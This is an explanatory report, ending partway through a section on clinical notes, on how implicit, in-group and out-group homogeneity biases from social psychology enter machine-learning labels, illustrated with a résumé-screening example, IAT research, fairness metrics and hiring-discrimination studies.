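# Implicit bias and in-group and out-group bias in machine learning data and models

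## What implicit bias, in-group bias and out-group bias mean

Implicit bias, in-group bias and out-group bias are social psychology terms for ways that someone's group membership affects how other people judge them. These biases matter in machine learning because models learn from examples that people write, choose and grade. If graders mark one group down, a model that accurately reproduces their grades will also mark that group down.

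A company that wants software to sort résumés might collect 20,000 old applications, each with the score a recruiter gave it at the time, and train a model to predict the score from the text. The score is the label, meaning the answer that the dataset holds for each example. Anyone who supplies labels is an annotator, including these recruiters, although they did not score the applications for this purpose. The engineers then delete each applicant's name, sex and race. Sex and race are protected attributes, characteristics that should not affect a hiring decision. The text still contains proxies, which are features that reveal a protected attribute. A postcode can be a proxy, and so can the captaincy of a women's rugby team.

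A recruiter shows implicit bias if they score the same project half a point higher under a man's name, even though they would sincerely deny that men make better engineers. A recruiter who favors applicants from their own university shows in-group bias. Psychologists use the term out-group homogeneity bias for seeing members of another group as all alike. For example, a recruiter might see two weak applications from an unfamiliar foreign university and assume that later ones are weak too, while judging graduates of local universities individually. In the dataset, all three biases appear only as scores that are higher or lower than the application deserved, and the model has only those scores to learn from.

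### Implicit bias

The idea of implicit bias comes from memory research. People who have glanced at a list of words will later complete word fragments with words from that list, even when they cannot recall seeing them. In *Implicit Social Cognition*, Greenwald and Banaji (1995) argued that social judgement often works the same way. They defined implicit stereotypes as "introspectively unidentified (or inaccurately identified) traces of past experience" that lead a person to attribute qualities to members of a social category.

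Banaji and Greenwald's own experiments show the mechanism. Participants read a list of names, some famous and some not. A day later they saw a longer list and judged whether each name belonged to a famous person. Obscure names from the day before now felt familiar, and participants often mistook that familiarity for fame. The researchers had attached male and female first names to the same surnames, so one person might see Peter Walker and another Susan Walker. Across four experiments with 186 participants, people made this mistake more often with men's names, and the experiments measured this difference without asking them what they thought of men and women.

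A procedure from 1968 is closer to the recruiter's task. Readers graded essays that carried either a man's or a woman's name, and they gave higher marks to those with a man's name. A later meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) found the evidence from this line of work weak on average. Greenwald and Banaji replied that the studies closest to the original procedure do support the original result. The effect seems real in some settings, but its size in a new setting is uncertain.

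In this report, implicit bias means a generalisation about a social group that affects a person's judgement without their intending it. This is looser than the 1995 definition, which also requires that the person cannot correctly identify the influence. Psychologists still disagree about whether people are unaware of such influences, and therefore about what the Implicit Association Test (IAT) measures. The IAT is a timed sorting task that infers associations from response speed. For a dataset, only the lack of intention matters, because a recruiter who partly suspects her own bias will record the same score as one who is unaware of it.

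Explicit bias, or explicit prejudice, is a generalisation or preference that a person states or endorses when asked. A person's explicit and implicit biases can differ. In one experiment that Greenwald and Banaji reviewed, White participants saw pairs of letter strings and pressed a key if both were real words. They responded faster to "white" with "smart" than to "black" with "smart", and the difference was as large among people who scored low on a prejudice questionnaire as among those who scored high. The difference did not appear with negative words such as "lazy", so the experiment shows a readier link between White and good qualities but not between Black and bad ones. The company would therefore learn little by asking its recruiters whether they are prejudiced. Some would conceal a view they hold, and others would answer honestly and still score candidates unevenly.

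### In-group bias

A person's in-groups are the groups they consider themselves part of, and all other groups are out-groups. A demographic form does not always show which groups a person identifies with. *The Social Psychology of Minorities* (Tajfel, 1978) describes essays by West Indian students in Britain, many of whom had expected their shared language and schooling to bring them acceptance in the "mother country". Other people treated them as different, and they slowly formed a new group identity as a result, with some writing that their black consciousness was born in Britain.

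In-group bias is the tendency to favour members of one's own group in judgement, help or reward. One obvious explanation is that groups that compete for something come to dislike each other, so Henri Tajfel, Michael Billig and their colleagues tested whether the bias would remain without conflict, history or self-interest. They reported the results in *Social Categorisation and Intergroup Behaviour* (1971). In the first series of experiments, 64 Bristol schoolboys aged fourteen and fifteen estimated the number of dots on a screen. The experimenters then assigned the boys to groups at random, but told each boy privately that he was an "overestimator" or an "underestimator". Each boy sat alone and divided small sums of money between two others, never himself, knowing only their code numbers and groups. The boys still favoured members of their own group when dividing the money.

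In a second series, the experimenters tested what the boys were trying to achieve, using grids of paired payments that set one aim against another. They had supposedly sorted the 48 boys in this series by their taste for the painters Klee and Kandinsky. A grid could run, for example, from 7 points for the in-group boy and 1 for the out-group boy to 19 and 25. Choosing 19 and 25 gives both boys more, and the chooser loses nothing by it. A boy who chooses 7 and 1 gives up 12 points for his own side in order to finish 6 ahead. The total paid to the two boys had no significant influence on the choices, while the in-group's own profit had some. Tajfel and colleagues found that the clearest effect was the attempt to make the difference between the groups as large as possible, even when the in-group received less as a result.

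These became known as minimal group experiments. Tajfel and Turner (1979) later concluded that open, organised conflict is often sufficient for discrimination between groups but not necessary. Lemyre cited more than 20 experiments in which categorisation alone produced favouritism "under certain conditions".

Fischer and Derham (2016), in *Is in-group bias culture-dependent?*, pooled 269 samples covering 21,266 people from 18 societies, and included real groups as well as minimal ones. The average effect was 0.369, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.327 to 0.410. This figure is a transformed correlation, not the standardised difference between averages (Cohen's d) that many psychology papers report. It is equivalent to an ordinary correlation of about 0.35, which means that group membership accounts for roughly an eighth of the variation in how people treat others. The effect varied considerably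 between societies, averaging 0.23 in British samples and 0.46 in American ones.

Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, also found in-group favouritism in a newer and larger single test. They had 1,850 people choose between a selfish split of money and one that cost them a little and gave another player much more. The odds of the generous choice were 4.57 times higher when the other player belonged to the in-group. At that ratio, someone who is generous to outsiders one time in five would be generous to insiders slightly more than half the time. Favouritism appeared in every country studied. These groups were not strictly minimal, because the experimenters had first made participants compete against a member of the other group for a bonus.

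Two findings qualify the claim that any division into groups is enough to produce bias. Ratner tested the assumption that labels such as "overestimator" carry no meaning, and found that participants pictured in-group faces more favourably but that the labels also affected how they pictured the faces. Some of the apparent effect of group membership may therefore be a reaction to the label's meaning. *Power and Status in Majority-Minority Relations*, a thesis from McMaster University, varied each group's control over the rewards. Members with little or no power did not discriminate when they handed out points, though they still showed prejudice in their attitudes. Recruiters and annotators do have this kind of power, so the finding gives the company little reason to expect that they won't discriminate.

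In-group bias can occur without dislike of outsiders. In the 20-country study, people who were more generous overall discriminated more between the groups than selfish people did. Fischer and Derham could not separate favouring the in-group from disparaging the out-group, because too few studies had measured the two separately. When ten applicants compete for one interview, a bonus for alumni of the recruiter's university harms the other applicants as much as a penalty on them would. The difference matters more for detecting the bias, because a search of the recruiters' notes for hostile remarks would miss the bonus.

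### When people favour the other group

In out-group favouritism, members of a group with low social status judge a higher-status group more favourably than their own. This sometimes happens, especially on indirect measures such as the IAT. For example, a woman who screens engineers may score men higher for the same reasons that a man does. A company therefore cannot rely on pairing each applicant with a recruiter from the same group, or on balancing the panel, to remove bias.

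In 1994, John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji drew attention to the way people sometimes hold unflattering stereotypes of their own group. The theories of the time could not easily explain this, because they treated stereotypes as a defence of oneself or one's group. Jost and Banaji proposed that people also have a motive to see the existing social order as fair, which they called system justification. If the order is fair, the groups at the top must deserve to be there. Other psychologists accept that people hold such stereotypes but doubt that this motive exists.

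An experiment that Jost published in 1997 shows a related effect in people's judgements of their own work. He had 132 Yale undergraduates list their thoughts on a topic, rate the result and say how much pay it deserved. Two judges who did not know the writers' sex saw no difference in quality between the men's and women's lists, but the women gave their own work lower pay and rated it as less insightful than the men did theirs. Any dataset built on self-assessments could contain the same bias, although the effect is not favouritism towards men as such.

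Status also affects how strongly people favour their own group. Higher-status groups showed more in-group bias in Fischer and Derham's data, and in the McMaster thesis discrimination rose with both status and power. If high-status recruiters favour their own group and some low-status recruiters favour it too, a balanced panel does not remove the bias, because both sets of errors benefit the same group.

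### Out-group homogeneity bias

"Out-group bias" is a loose term. It can mean treating outsiders worse, which is the counterpart of in-group bias, or it can mean seeing the members of another group as more similar to one another than the members of one's own. The second meaning is also called out-group homogeneity bias.

In 1980, George Quattrone and Edward Jones ran the study that most later work cites, with students at Princeton and Rutgers. The students watched a video of a young man making a simple choice, such as whether to wait alone or with other people. Some believed he attended their own university, and others believed he attended the rival one. They then estimated what share of students at his university would make the same choice. Viewers generalised more from his choice when they thought he attended the rival university. Devos, Comby and Deschamps (1996), in *Asymmetries in Judgements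 of Ingroup and Outgroup Variability*, also credit Quattrone and Jones with the simplest way to measure the effect, which is to have people rate a group on a scale from "almost all are alike" to "all are completely different".

The experiment's result applies readily to hiring. If a graduate of an unfamiliar university disappoints a recruiter, she expects less of the next one from there, but if a graduate of her own university disappoints her, she puts it down to a bad year.

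Familiarity is the most common explanation for why people see out-groups as less varied than their own groups, and part of the explanation is statistical. A person who has met *n* members of a group and uses the variance among them as an estimate for the whole group will, on average, get (*n* − 1)/*n* of the true variance. That is half for two people and 95% for twenty. Most people meet more members of their own groups than of others, so they would underestimate the variety of outsiders even without prejudice. Familiarity cannot be the whole explanation, though, because men and women each see the other sex as less varied than their own.

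The evidence is also mixed. On average the effect is small, and it is weaker between groups invented in a laboratory than between real ones. Devos and colleagues reviewed more than 40 studies and gave equal attention to the opposite result, in which people see their own group as more uniform. This tends to happen in small minorities and on traits that a group considers central to its identity. Devos and colleagues also warned that the measures are not interchangeable. Asking for the range that holds the middle half of a group measures something different from asking what percentage fits the stereotype.

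The perception that one group's members vary more than another's is sometimes partly right. Guinote et al. (2002) let high-power and low-power groups interact, and outside observers rated the members of the high-power groups as differing more from one another. A researcher who questions only one group cannot tell a real difference like this from a bias, so careful studies have each group judge both.

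### Gaps that are not biases of judgement

Suppose the company finds that its recruiters gave Group A higher average scores than Group B. In this and all the examples that follow, Group A is the advantaged group and Group B is the disadvantaged group. This difference between the groups may or may not come from biased recruiters.

A recruiter's lower score for a Group B applicant could come from an accurate generalisation. Suppose 60% of Group A's applicants know the programming language the job requires, and 40% of Group B's do. A recruiter who knew nothing else about two applicants and guessed that the one from Group A knew the language would be right more often than wrong. But a résumé usually lists the languages an applicant knows. Once the recruiter has read that list, the group average adds no information about this skill, and a lower score for a Group B applicant who knows the language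 is an error. If the résumé doesn't list languages, the average is still informative, but an employer may be forbidden to use it because group membership is a protected attribute.

A bias can be implicit even when the belief behind it is accurate, because a correct belief can influence a judgement without the judge intending it. Greenwald and Banaji collected older definitions of "stereotype", and while some require the belief to be exaggerated or a poor match for the facts, others require only a set of beliefs about a group. People constantly generalise from categories, "rightly or wrongly" as Tajfel put it, to make sense of a crowded social world. In the minimal group experiments, accurate beliefs about the groups could not explain the boys' bias, because the experimenters assigned the groups at random and there was no real difference in merit to respond to.

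The gap could also come from past inequality. If the best local training programme turned Group B away for decades, recruiters who give the same training the same score, whoever had it, will still give Group B a lower average. Retraining the recruiters would not close this gap. Tajfel insisted that any account of relations between groups must begin with such economic and historical conditions. He also described a feedback loop in which unequal conditions shape what people believe about a group, and those beliefs shape how they treat it. Real datasets will often contain both an inherited gap and a biased judgement of it, and no one can tell from the scores alone how much of the difference comes from each.

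### How machine learning guides use the same words

Engineers often learn these terms from training courses rather than psychology journals, and the courses use them with different meanings. Google's machine learning course for developers is a good example.

| Term | In psychology | In Google's course |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias | A generalisation about a social group that affects judgement without intention | Assumptions from one's own thinking and experience that do not hold more generally |
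| In-group bias | Favouring members of one's own group | A preference for one's own group, or for characteristics one shares |
| Out-group homogeneity bias | Seeing out-group members as more alike than in-group members | Stereotyping individual outsiders, or seeing their characteristics as more uniform |
| Gap inherited from past inequality | Not a bias of judgement | "Historical bias", a property of the data |

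The meaning of implicit bias shifts the most. The course's example is an engineer who builds a gesture-recognition model and treats a shake of the head as "no", although in some regions it means "yes". The engineer over-generalises from personal experience, which need not involve an opinion of any social group. The course's definition also does not mention a lack of intention or awareness, and the word "unconsciously" appears instead under confirmation bias. A team could correct every mislabelled head shake without checking how recruiters scored women, so when a team reports that it has checked for implicit bias, it is worth asking which meaning it used.

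Google classifies both in-group bias and out-group homogeneity bias as forms of "group attribution bias", a tendency to extend what is true of individuals to their whole group. This definition fits out-group homogeneity bias well, but it fits in-group bias poorly because the Bristol boys knew nothing about any individual that they could have extended to a group. In the course's examples, which also involve a résumé screener, two engineers believe that people who attended the same computer-science academy as they did are better qualified, and that everyone who did not attend such an academy lacks the expertise. In both examples, the people who build the model are biased, whereas in the company's case the bias came earlier, from recruiters who may have left years before anyone considered building a model.

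In optimisation theory, "implicit bias" refers to a different subject, the tendency of a training algorithm to settle on one solution among many that fit the data equally well.

### Measures of a model's decisions

Engineers need more than definitions of human bias to check the finished screener, so they compare its decisions across groups using a few common measures.

Suppose 100 people from each group apply. Sixty in Group A and forty in Group B could do the job well. The screener passes 50 people from Group A, 48 of them suitable, and 35 from Group B, 32 of them suitable. The true positive rate is the share of truly suitable applicants whom the screener passes:

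- Group A: 48 / 60 = 80%
- Group B: 32 / 40 = 80%

Equal opportunity requires this rate to be the same in every group, and the screener meets that requirement. Demographic parity requires the share of all applicants who pass to be the same in every group. The screener doesn't meet this requirement because it passes 50% of Group A and 35% of Group B. Demographic parity requires equal pass rates despite the difference between sixty and forty suitable applicants, which equal opportunity takes as given. The choice between the two criteria can't be settled by calculation because it depends partly on whether one thinks the employer should be responsible for the inequality behind that difference.

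Calculating a true positive rate also requires knowing who was truly suitable. The true label, where one exists, is the one an accurate and unbiased judge would have given, and the recorded label is the one in the dataset. Suppose the recruiters recognised all sixty suitable people in Group A but only thirty of the forty in Group B. Errors like these, which systematically favour or disadvantage a group, are called label bias. Suppose also that a different screener still passes 48 of the suitable people in Group A, or 80%, but in Group B passes 24 of the thirty the recruiters recognised and none of the ten they overlooked. Measured against the recorded labels, which are usually all the company has, its rate for Group B is 24 / 30, or 80%, so it appears to satisfy equal opportunity. Measured against the true labels, its rate for Group B is 24 / 40, or 60%.

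## Whether to test the people who produce the data

If the company's recruiters overlook a quarter of the suitable applicants in Group B, the company will want to know which recruiters are responsible. The Implicit Association Test looks like a way to identify them. The company could give the test to every recruiter, or to every annotator it hires for a new dataset, and then exclude the people with the highest scores or give their labels less weight.

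The evidence is against testing the people who produce the data for implicit bias. A single sitting of the Implicit Association Test (IAT) measures one person too imprecisely, and even precise scores would predict only a little of how people treat others. Project Implicit, the non-profit organisation that hosts the test online, writes in *About the IAT* that the test "cannot and should not be used for diagnostic or selection purposes", and gives hiring and qualification decisions as examples. It also considers it unethical for employers to make staff take the test on the Project Implicit site or share their results.

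### How the test works

*Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard procedure for the IAT. In the race version, which compares White people and Black people, faces and words appear on a screen one at a time, and the participant sorts each one by pressing a left or right key. The usual test has 190 trials in seven blocks. It is based on the assumption that people sort things faster when the things that share a key are already linked in their minds.

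| Block | Trials | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Group A | Group B |
| 2 | 20 | Pleasant | Unpleasant |
| 3 | 20 | Group A or pleasant | Group B or unpleasant |
| 4 | 40 | Group A or pleasant | Group B or unpleasant |
| 5 | 30 | Group B | Group A |
| 6 | 20 | Group B or pleasant | Group A or unpleasant |
| 7 | 40 | Group B or pleasant | Group A or unpleasant |

Blocks 1, 2 and 5 are practice and do not count towards the score. In the other four, faces and words alternate. Usually, half the participants get the two pairings in the opposite order, because the order can affect the result. A participant who presses the wrong key has to correct the mistake while the response is still being timed, so mistakes count as slow responses.

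The result is called the D score. The researcher discards any trial that took more than ten seconds, and excludes any participant who took less than 300 milliseconds on more than a tenth of their trials, since people that fast are pressing keys without trying to be accurate. The researcher then compares block 6 with block 3 and block 7 with block 4, each time dividing the difference between the two average times by the standard deviation of all the participant's times in those two blocks. D is the average of the two quotients.

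Suppose a recruiter averages 800 milliseconds in block 3 and 920 in block 6, with a standard deviation of 300 across both blocks. In blocks 4 and 7 she averages 740 and 824, with a standard deviation of 280.

- Blocks 3 and 6: (920 − 800) / 300 = 0.40
- Blocks 4 and 7: (824 − 740) / 280 = 0.30
- D = (0.40 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.35

The score is positive because she was faster when Group A shared a key with pleasant words. Dividing by her own standard deviation keeps people who are slow and erratic on every trial from getting large scores for that reason alone. D ranges from −2 to 2, and Project Implicit used to tell people that 0.15 meant a weak bias, 0.35 a moderate one and 0.65 a strong one. It would have told this recruiter that she had a moderate bias, based on a delay of about a tenth of a second per trial.

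### How well one sitting measures one person

The same person's responses on implicit measures often change from one occasion to the next (Elder, Wilson and Calanchini, 2024), although psychologists at first assumed that these measures would pick up stable differences between people. Greenwald and Lai (2020) pooled 58 studies in which people took an IAT twice, and the two scores correlated at 0.50 on average. Internal consistency within a single sitting was much higher, averaging 0.80. These figures suggest that about half of the variation in scores reflects lasting differences between people, 30% reflects something about the occasion, and 20% is noise.

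A correlation of 0.50 is good enough for comparing the averages of large groups but poor for choosing individuals. Suppose the company tests fifty recruiters and excludes the ten with the highest scores. If scores follow a bell curve, only about four of those ten would be in the top ten again on a second test, so the other six would have been excluded largely because of the day they took the first one.

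Averaging repeated tests gives a more reliable score. Greenwald and colleagues compare the test to measuring blood pressure, which researchers do several times before they classify anyone. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of *k* tests, each with reliability *r*, is *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). For eight tests at 0.50 it gives 0.89, and eight IATs that people took over two years did reach 0.89. To match that, the company would need to test each recruiter eight times for each pair of groups it cared about.

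Cummins and Hussey (2026), in *The individual-level precision of implicit measures*, worked out how wide the margin of error is around one person's score. They used data from Project Implicit's website, including 6,902 people who had taken an IAT on race, politics or self-esteem. For each person they drew a new set of trials at random from that person's own trials, allowing repeats, and rescored it. They did this 2,000 times to see how much the score moved. For the race test, they reported these intervals:

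| D score | Project Implicit's former label | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No bias | −0.38 to 0.38 |
| 0.15 | Weak | −0.21 to 0.51 |
| 0.35 | Moderate | 0.02 to 0.68 |
| 0.65 | Strong | 0.36 to 0.94 |

The recruiter who scored 0.35 could have almost no bias or a strong one. These intervals are probably too narrow for the company's purpose, because resampling trials from one sitting does not measure how much her score would change by next month. Another indirect test would not solve the problem, since the IAT was generally the most precise of the six that Cummins and Hussey compared. Project Implicit has since changed the feedback it gives.

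A company setting a cut-off would also need to know which score means "no preference", and psychologists dispute this too. Hart Blanton and colleagues argued in 2015 that the neutral point on the race test is about half a standard deviation above zero, and that the test therefore overstates the share of people who prefer White people by about 30%. Greenwald and colleagues defend zero with a meta-analysis of 36 studies, in which IAT scores were related to one another as expected if zero is neutral.

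### How well scores predict behaviour

A company could in principle get a steadier score by paying for repeated testing, but it would still need evidence that people with high scores treat Group B worse.

*Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues, 2009) pooled 122 reports and found an encouraging average correlation of 0.27 between IAT scores and people's behaviour, judgements and physical reactions. The reports covered many subjects besides discrimination, including consumer choices and drug use. *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues, 2013) looked only at race and ethnicity. It found an average correlation of 0.14, and the IAT predicted discrimination no better than simple questionnaires did. *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues,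 2018) gathered 217 reports on 36,071 people, covering gender, age, sexuality and other groups as well as race, and found an average correlation of about 0.10.

A correlation of 0.10 is of little use for screening. Suppose the company excludes the half of its recruiters with the higher IAT scores. If both scores and discrimination follow bell curves, the company will remove about 53% of the recruiters who discriminate more than the median, compared with 50% if it chose recruiters at random.

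Defenders of the test can fairly answer that results vary widely around this average. Kurdi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.37 in the studies with the best methods. These studies used the standard IAT, measured how people treated both groups rather than one, and tested an association closely related to the behaviour. The correlation was 0.02 in the studies that did worst on these points. The higher figure comes from only 13 results, but a company could copy most of the methods behind it. Even at 0.37, excluding the half of recruiters with the highest scores would remove only 62% of those who discriminate more than the median.

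The newest evidence comes from an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design and run a study together. Axt, Connor and colleagues (2026), in *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes*, gave 2,114 White Americans several indirect tests, questionnaires about their racial attitudes, and laboratory tasks that measured discrimination. The questionnaires explained about 45% of the variation in discrimination, and the indirect tests explained about 2.5% beyond that. Because the analysis corrected for measurement error, the low reliability of the IAT cannot account for the gap.

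This doesn't mean the company should use a questionnaire instead, since recruiters, unlike volunteers in a study, have reason to hide their views from their employer. The collaborators agree that the next step is to study organisations where people are accountable for their decisions. Such studies are rare. Kurdi and colleagues mention an untypical example that used an IAT on body weight with hiring managers in Sweden.

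Project Implicit accepts that the IAT does not predict behaviour well. It says the test was never meant to predict particular acts of discrimination, and that it prompts people to think about associations they may not have noticed.

### Caution and faking

People can respond slowly on the Implicit Association Test even when they don't find an association difficult. In *Challenging the Mechanism for the Implicit Association Test*, LaFollette, Rubez and colleagues (2026) reanalysed data from 115,601 people on 39 topics, from age and race to economic policy. They used a racing diffusion model, in which evidence for each of the two keys builds up over time and the person presses the first key whose evidence reaches a threshold. A person can be slow because the evidence builds slowly, which means the decision is hard, or because the threshold is high, which means the person wants to be more certain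 before pressing. LaFollette and colleagues call this wish for more certainty response caution.

The study found that response caution explained a significant amount of the variation in D scores beyond that explained by the ease of the decision, which is what the score is usually taken to reflect. According to *Are You Biased, or Just Cautious?*, an article from LaFollette's own institution, Chicago Booth, people tend to be especially careful on the pairing that goes against the stereotype, and this raises their scores. Two recruiters could therefore both score 0.35, one because the pairing was hard for her and the other because she was anxious not to make a mistake on it. In an earlier conference poster, *Dissociating Effects of Automatic from Controlled Processing*, LaFollette and Rubez (2023) reported that caution distorts scores more on socially sensitive topics, which are the ones a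 company would test.

The researchers do not think that their result invalidates the IAT. Caution was also the best predictor of the bias that people openly reported, which makes it harder to dismiss as mere error unrelated to attitudes. But a company that excluded people for high scores would still lose some of its most careful annotators.

People can also fake the test. Greenwald and Lai report that few participants work out how to do this on their own, but most can if they are told to slow down on one of the two pairings. They see little evidence that many people try this in research or teaching, where nothing depends on the score. If people's work depended on it, they would soon tell each other how to fake it.

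### The dispute over awareness

One argument for testing people rather than asking them is that they may not know about their own biases. In 2014 Adam Hahn and colleagues tested whether people are unaware of the associations that the IAT measures. They explained to participants how the test works and gave them two practice tests on other subjects. The participants then predicted their results on five tests they had not yet taken, which compared White people with Black, Latino and Asian people, celebrities with ordinary people, and children with adults. The predictions were accurate enough for Hahn and colleagues to conclude that people are somewhat aware of these associations. Greenwald and Lai accept that the predictions were accurate, but argue that the accuracy may have other explanations, which will be difficult to rule out.

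Many of the test's defenders no longer rely on the word "unconscious". Greenwald now uses "implicit" to mean only that a measure is indirect. Ratliff and Smith, who have both held positions at Project Implicit, point out in *The Implicit Association Test* (2024) that no existing measure can show an effect that lies entirely outside awareness. They prefer to call a bias implicit when it is automatic, chiefly meaning that people do not intend it or cannot stop it once it has started.

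Olivier Corneille and Bertram Gawronski found no compelling evidence that implicit measures are less affected than questionnaires by the wish to look good, according to the psychologist Michael Inzlicht's summary of their paper. Scores shift with the race of the experimenter and with whether people take the test in public or in private. Gawronski still thinks that people probably act in biased ways without being aware of it, but he objects that researchers gave people a computer task when they should have looked for the bias in real behaviour.

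The company does not need to settle this dispute, since only the lack of intention matters for its dataset. But the more accurately people can predict their own results, the less the test adds to what they could have reported.

### Persons or places

Some psychologists who value the IAT agree that it is a poor measure of individuals, but think it is a better measure of the places where they live and work. In *The Bias of Crowds* (2017), Keith Payne and colleagues proposed that most of the systematic variation in implicit bias comes from situations, whether brief, such as a conversation with a Black experimenter, or lasting, such as living in a particular state. Their main evidence was that the average scores of White respondents in each US state barely changed in ten years, although individuals' scores change a great deal. Ratliff and Smith describe later studies that link the average scores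 of counties to racial disparities in school discipline and police stops. Average anti-Black bias among White people is also higher today in counties that depended more on slave labour in 1860.

If this is right, replacing a recruiter would do little good, because her successor would work in the same office and live in the same town. Critics replied that Payne and colleagues underestimated the evidence for lasting differences between people. Paul Connor and Ellen Evers argued in 2020 that implicit bias is probably a trait of individuals, and that the IAT measures it noisily. The stability of state averages also fits their view, because noise cancels out when researchers average thousands of scores.

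The eight-test average that reached 0.89 also seems to support Connor and Evers, since it shows that individuals differ consistently over two years. This is not conclusive, because those tests measured associations with alcohol rather than race, and most people's surroundings also change little in two years. The company doesn't need to settle this dispute either, since a single score describes a recruiter poorly on one view and mostly describes her surroundings on the other.

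### Measuring judgements instead

A company that only wanted to give some recruiters' scores less weight would still not know how much to correct them, or whether they need correcting at all, because D measures relative response speed and no formula converts a D of 0.35 into points on a job application. Real applicants also belong to several groups at once, and Greenwald and colleagues know of no way to make an IAT measure associations specific to Black women, for example, rather than to Black people or women in general.

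The psychologist Jan De Houwer has suggested treating a biased IAT result as an example of biased behaviour, rather than as evidence of something hidden in the mind. Ratliff and Smith endorse this view in part. Biased scoring of job applications is another example, and it is the one that ends up in the dataset. A data team can study it directly by repeating the 1968 essay experiment with job applications and comparing the scores that go with each group's names. This measures the bias in points, on the same scale as the labels.

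This kind of test is also noisy when it is used on one person. Suppose each recruiter scores pairs of equally good applications, and the gap within a pair varies with a standard deviation of one point. After 16 pairs, the margin of error on one recruiter's average gap is about half a point, so a half-point bias would be barely detectable. With 20 recruiters scoring 16 pairs each, the margin on the overall average falls to about a tenth of a point. The team can learn whether its recruiters as a group mark Group B down, and by how much, from a fairly small number of pairs per recruiter, but it would need many more to single out individuals.

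The IAT still has modest uses. Researchers with many participants can use it to compare groups. A company can also invite its annotators to take it privately, perhaps alongside bias training, as long as they are free to refuse and nobody asks for their scores.

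## Finding where biased judgements enter a dataset

The company can measure how its current recruiters score paired applications, but its 20,000 old scores have already been given, and other people also judged the applicants. To find those other judgements, a data team can list every point at which one person judged another before the data reached the model. At each point, the team asks who the judge was, what they could see, and what their task was.

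A judge can be biased by a person's group only if something reveals that group, so what the judge could see matters. The company's engineers deleted the applicants' names before training, but the recruiters had read those names before scoring, so the deletion did not change any scores the names had influenced.

The task matters because some questions leave more room for bias than others. A recruiter can check a résumé for three years' experience with databases, but to decide whether someone would "fit in", she must supply her own standard, and resemblance to herself is an easy one to use. In-group bias depends on the groups of both the recruiter and the candidate, so nobody can test for it later if the company did not store the recruiter's identity with each score.

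For the résumé screener, the list might look like this:

| Point | Judge | What the judge could see | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier career | Teachers and former managers | The applicant, often for years | Give grades and promotions |
| Referral | Current employees | A friend or former colleague | Recommend someone |
| First sift | An assistant | The whole application, with the name | Discard weak applications |
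| Score | A recruiter | The whole application, with the name | Rate the applicant |
| Interview | A manager | Face, accent and approximate age | Decide who would fit the team |
| Data preparation | Engineers | A spreadsheet | Choose which applications to keep and what to predict |

Bias is easy to overlook at two of these points. If the assistant discarded good applications from Group B, those people never received a score, so examining the scores will not reveal the loss. If a former manager passed over a Group B employee for promotion, the résumé shows only a junior job title, which the recruiter and the model both treat as a fact about the applicant. The engineers also decide whose judgements the model will learn, for example by having it predict recruiters' scores rather than interview results.

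### Past decisions used as labels

Amazon's abandoned hiring tool is a well-known example of a model that learned from an employer's own records. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, relied on five unnamed people who knew the project. Starting in 2014, a team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, using résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men. The models gave little weight to common skills such as programming languages, and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". They marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges.

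Amazon edited the models to treat particular terms neutrally, but could not be sure that the models would not use other proxies. The tool also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. It said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

Dastin does not report exactly what the training labels were, so the case does not establish that Amazon's recruiters had marked women down. The penalty on the word "women's" could have come from their decisions or from the engineers' choice of whom to compare past hires with. Suppose 900 men and 100 equally good women apply to a company, and its recruiters hire a tenth of each. Women are then 10% of those hired and 10% of those rejected, so penalising the word would not help a model tell the two groups apart.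 But Amazon wanted a tool that could search the web for people worth recruiting. If engineers train a model to tell past hires from people on the web, and 30% of the people on the web are women, the word will count against an applicant even though the recruiters treated men and women alike.

Researchers can test employers' decisions directly with a correspondence experiment, in which they send out fictitious applications with randomly assigned names. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan ran one in Boston and Chicago about twenty years ago. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024), equivalent résumés received 50% more callbacks with distinctively White names such as Emily and Greg than with distinctively Black names such as Lakisha and Jamal.

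Kline, Rose and Walters ran a much larger version in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). They sent more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies, sampling up to 125 jobs per company, each in a different county. Each job received up to four pairs of applications, and in each pair one application had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. Work history, schooling and other details also varied at random. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names. Among names of the same race and sex, the particular first name made no detectable difference, which suggests employers were mainly responding to the race and sex a name conveyed.

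A gap of two percentage points is small compared with the earlier result, but it varied between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The gap would be about 4 points at a company one standard deviation above the average and almost zero at a company one below. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts Black applicants lost. A team that trains a model on one employer's decisions therefore cannot assume the national average applies to its data.

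The results for sex show that an average can hide bias. Men and women were equally likely to hear back overall, but the gap between them had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across companies, because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. If the résumé company has several offices, it should compare scores within each office before concluding that its recruiters treat men and women alike.

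### Notes that people write about others

Many datasets contain descriptions of people as well as decisions about them. Medical records are the best-studied example. For *Physician Use of Stigmatizing Language in Patient Medical Records*, Park, Saha and colleagues (2021) read 600 notes by 138 clinicians and identified five kinds of negative language. One kind casts doubt on the patient, as in "He claims that nicotine patches don't work for him." A clinician could have recorded the same information by writing that the patches had not worked.

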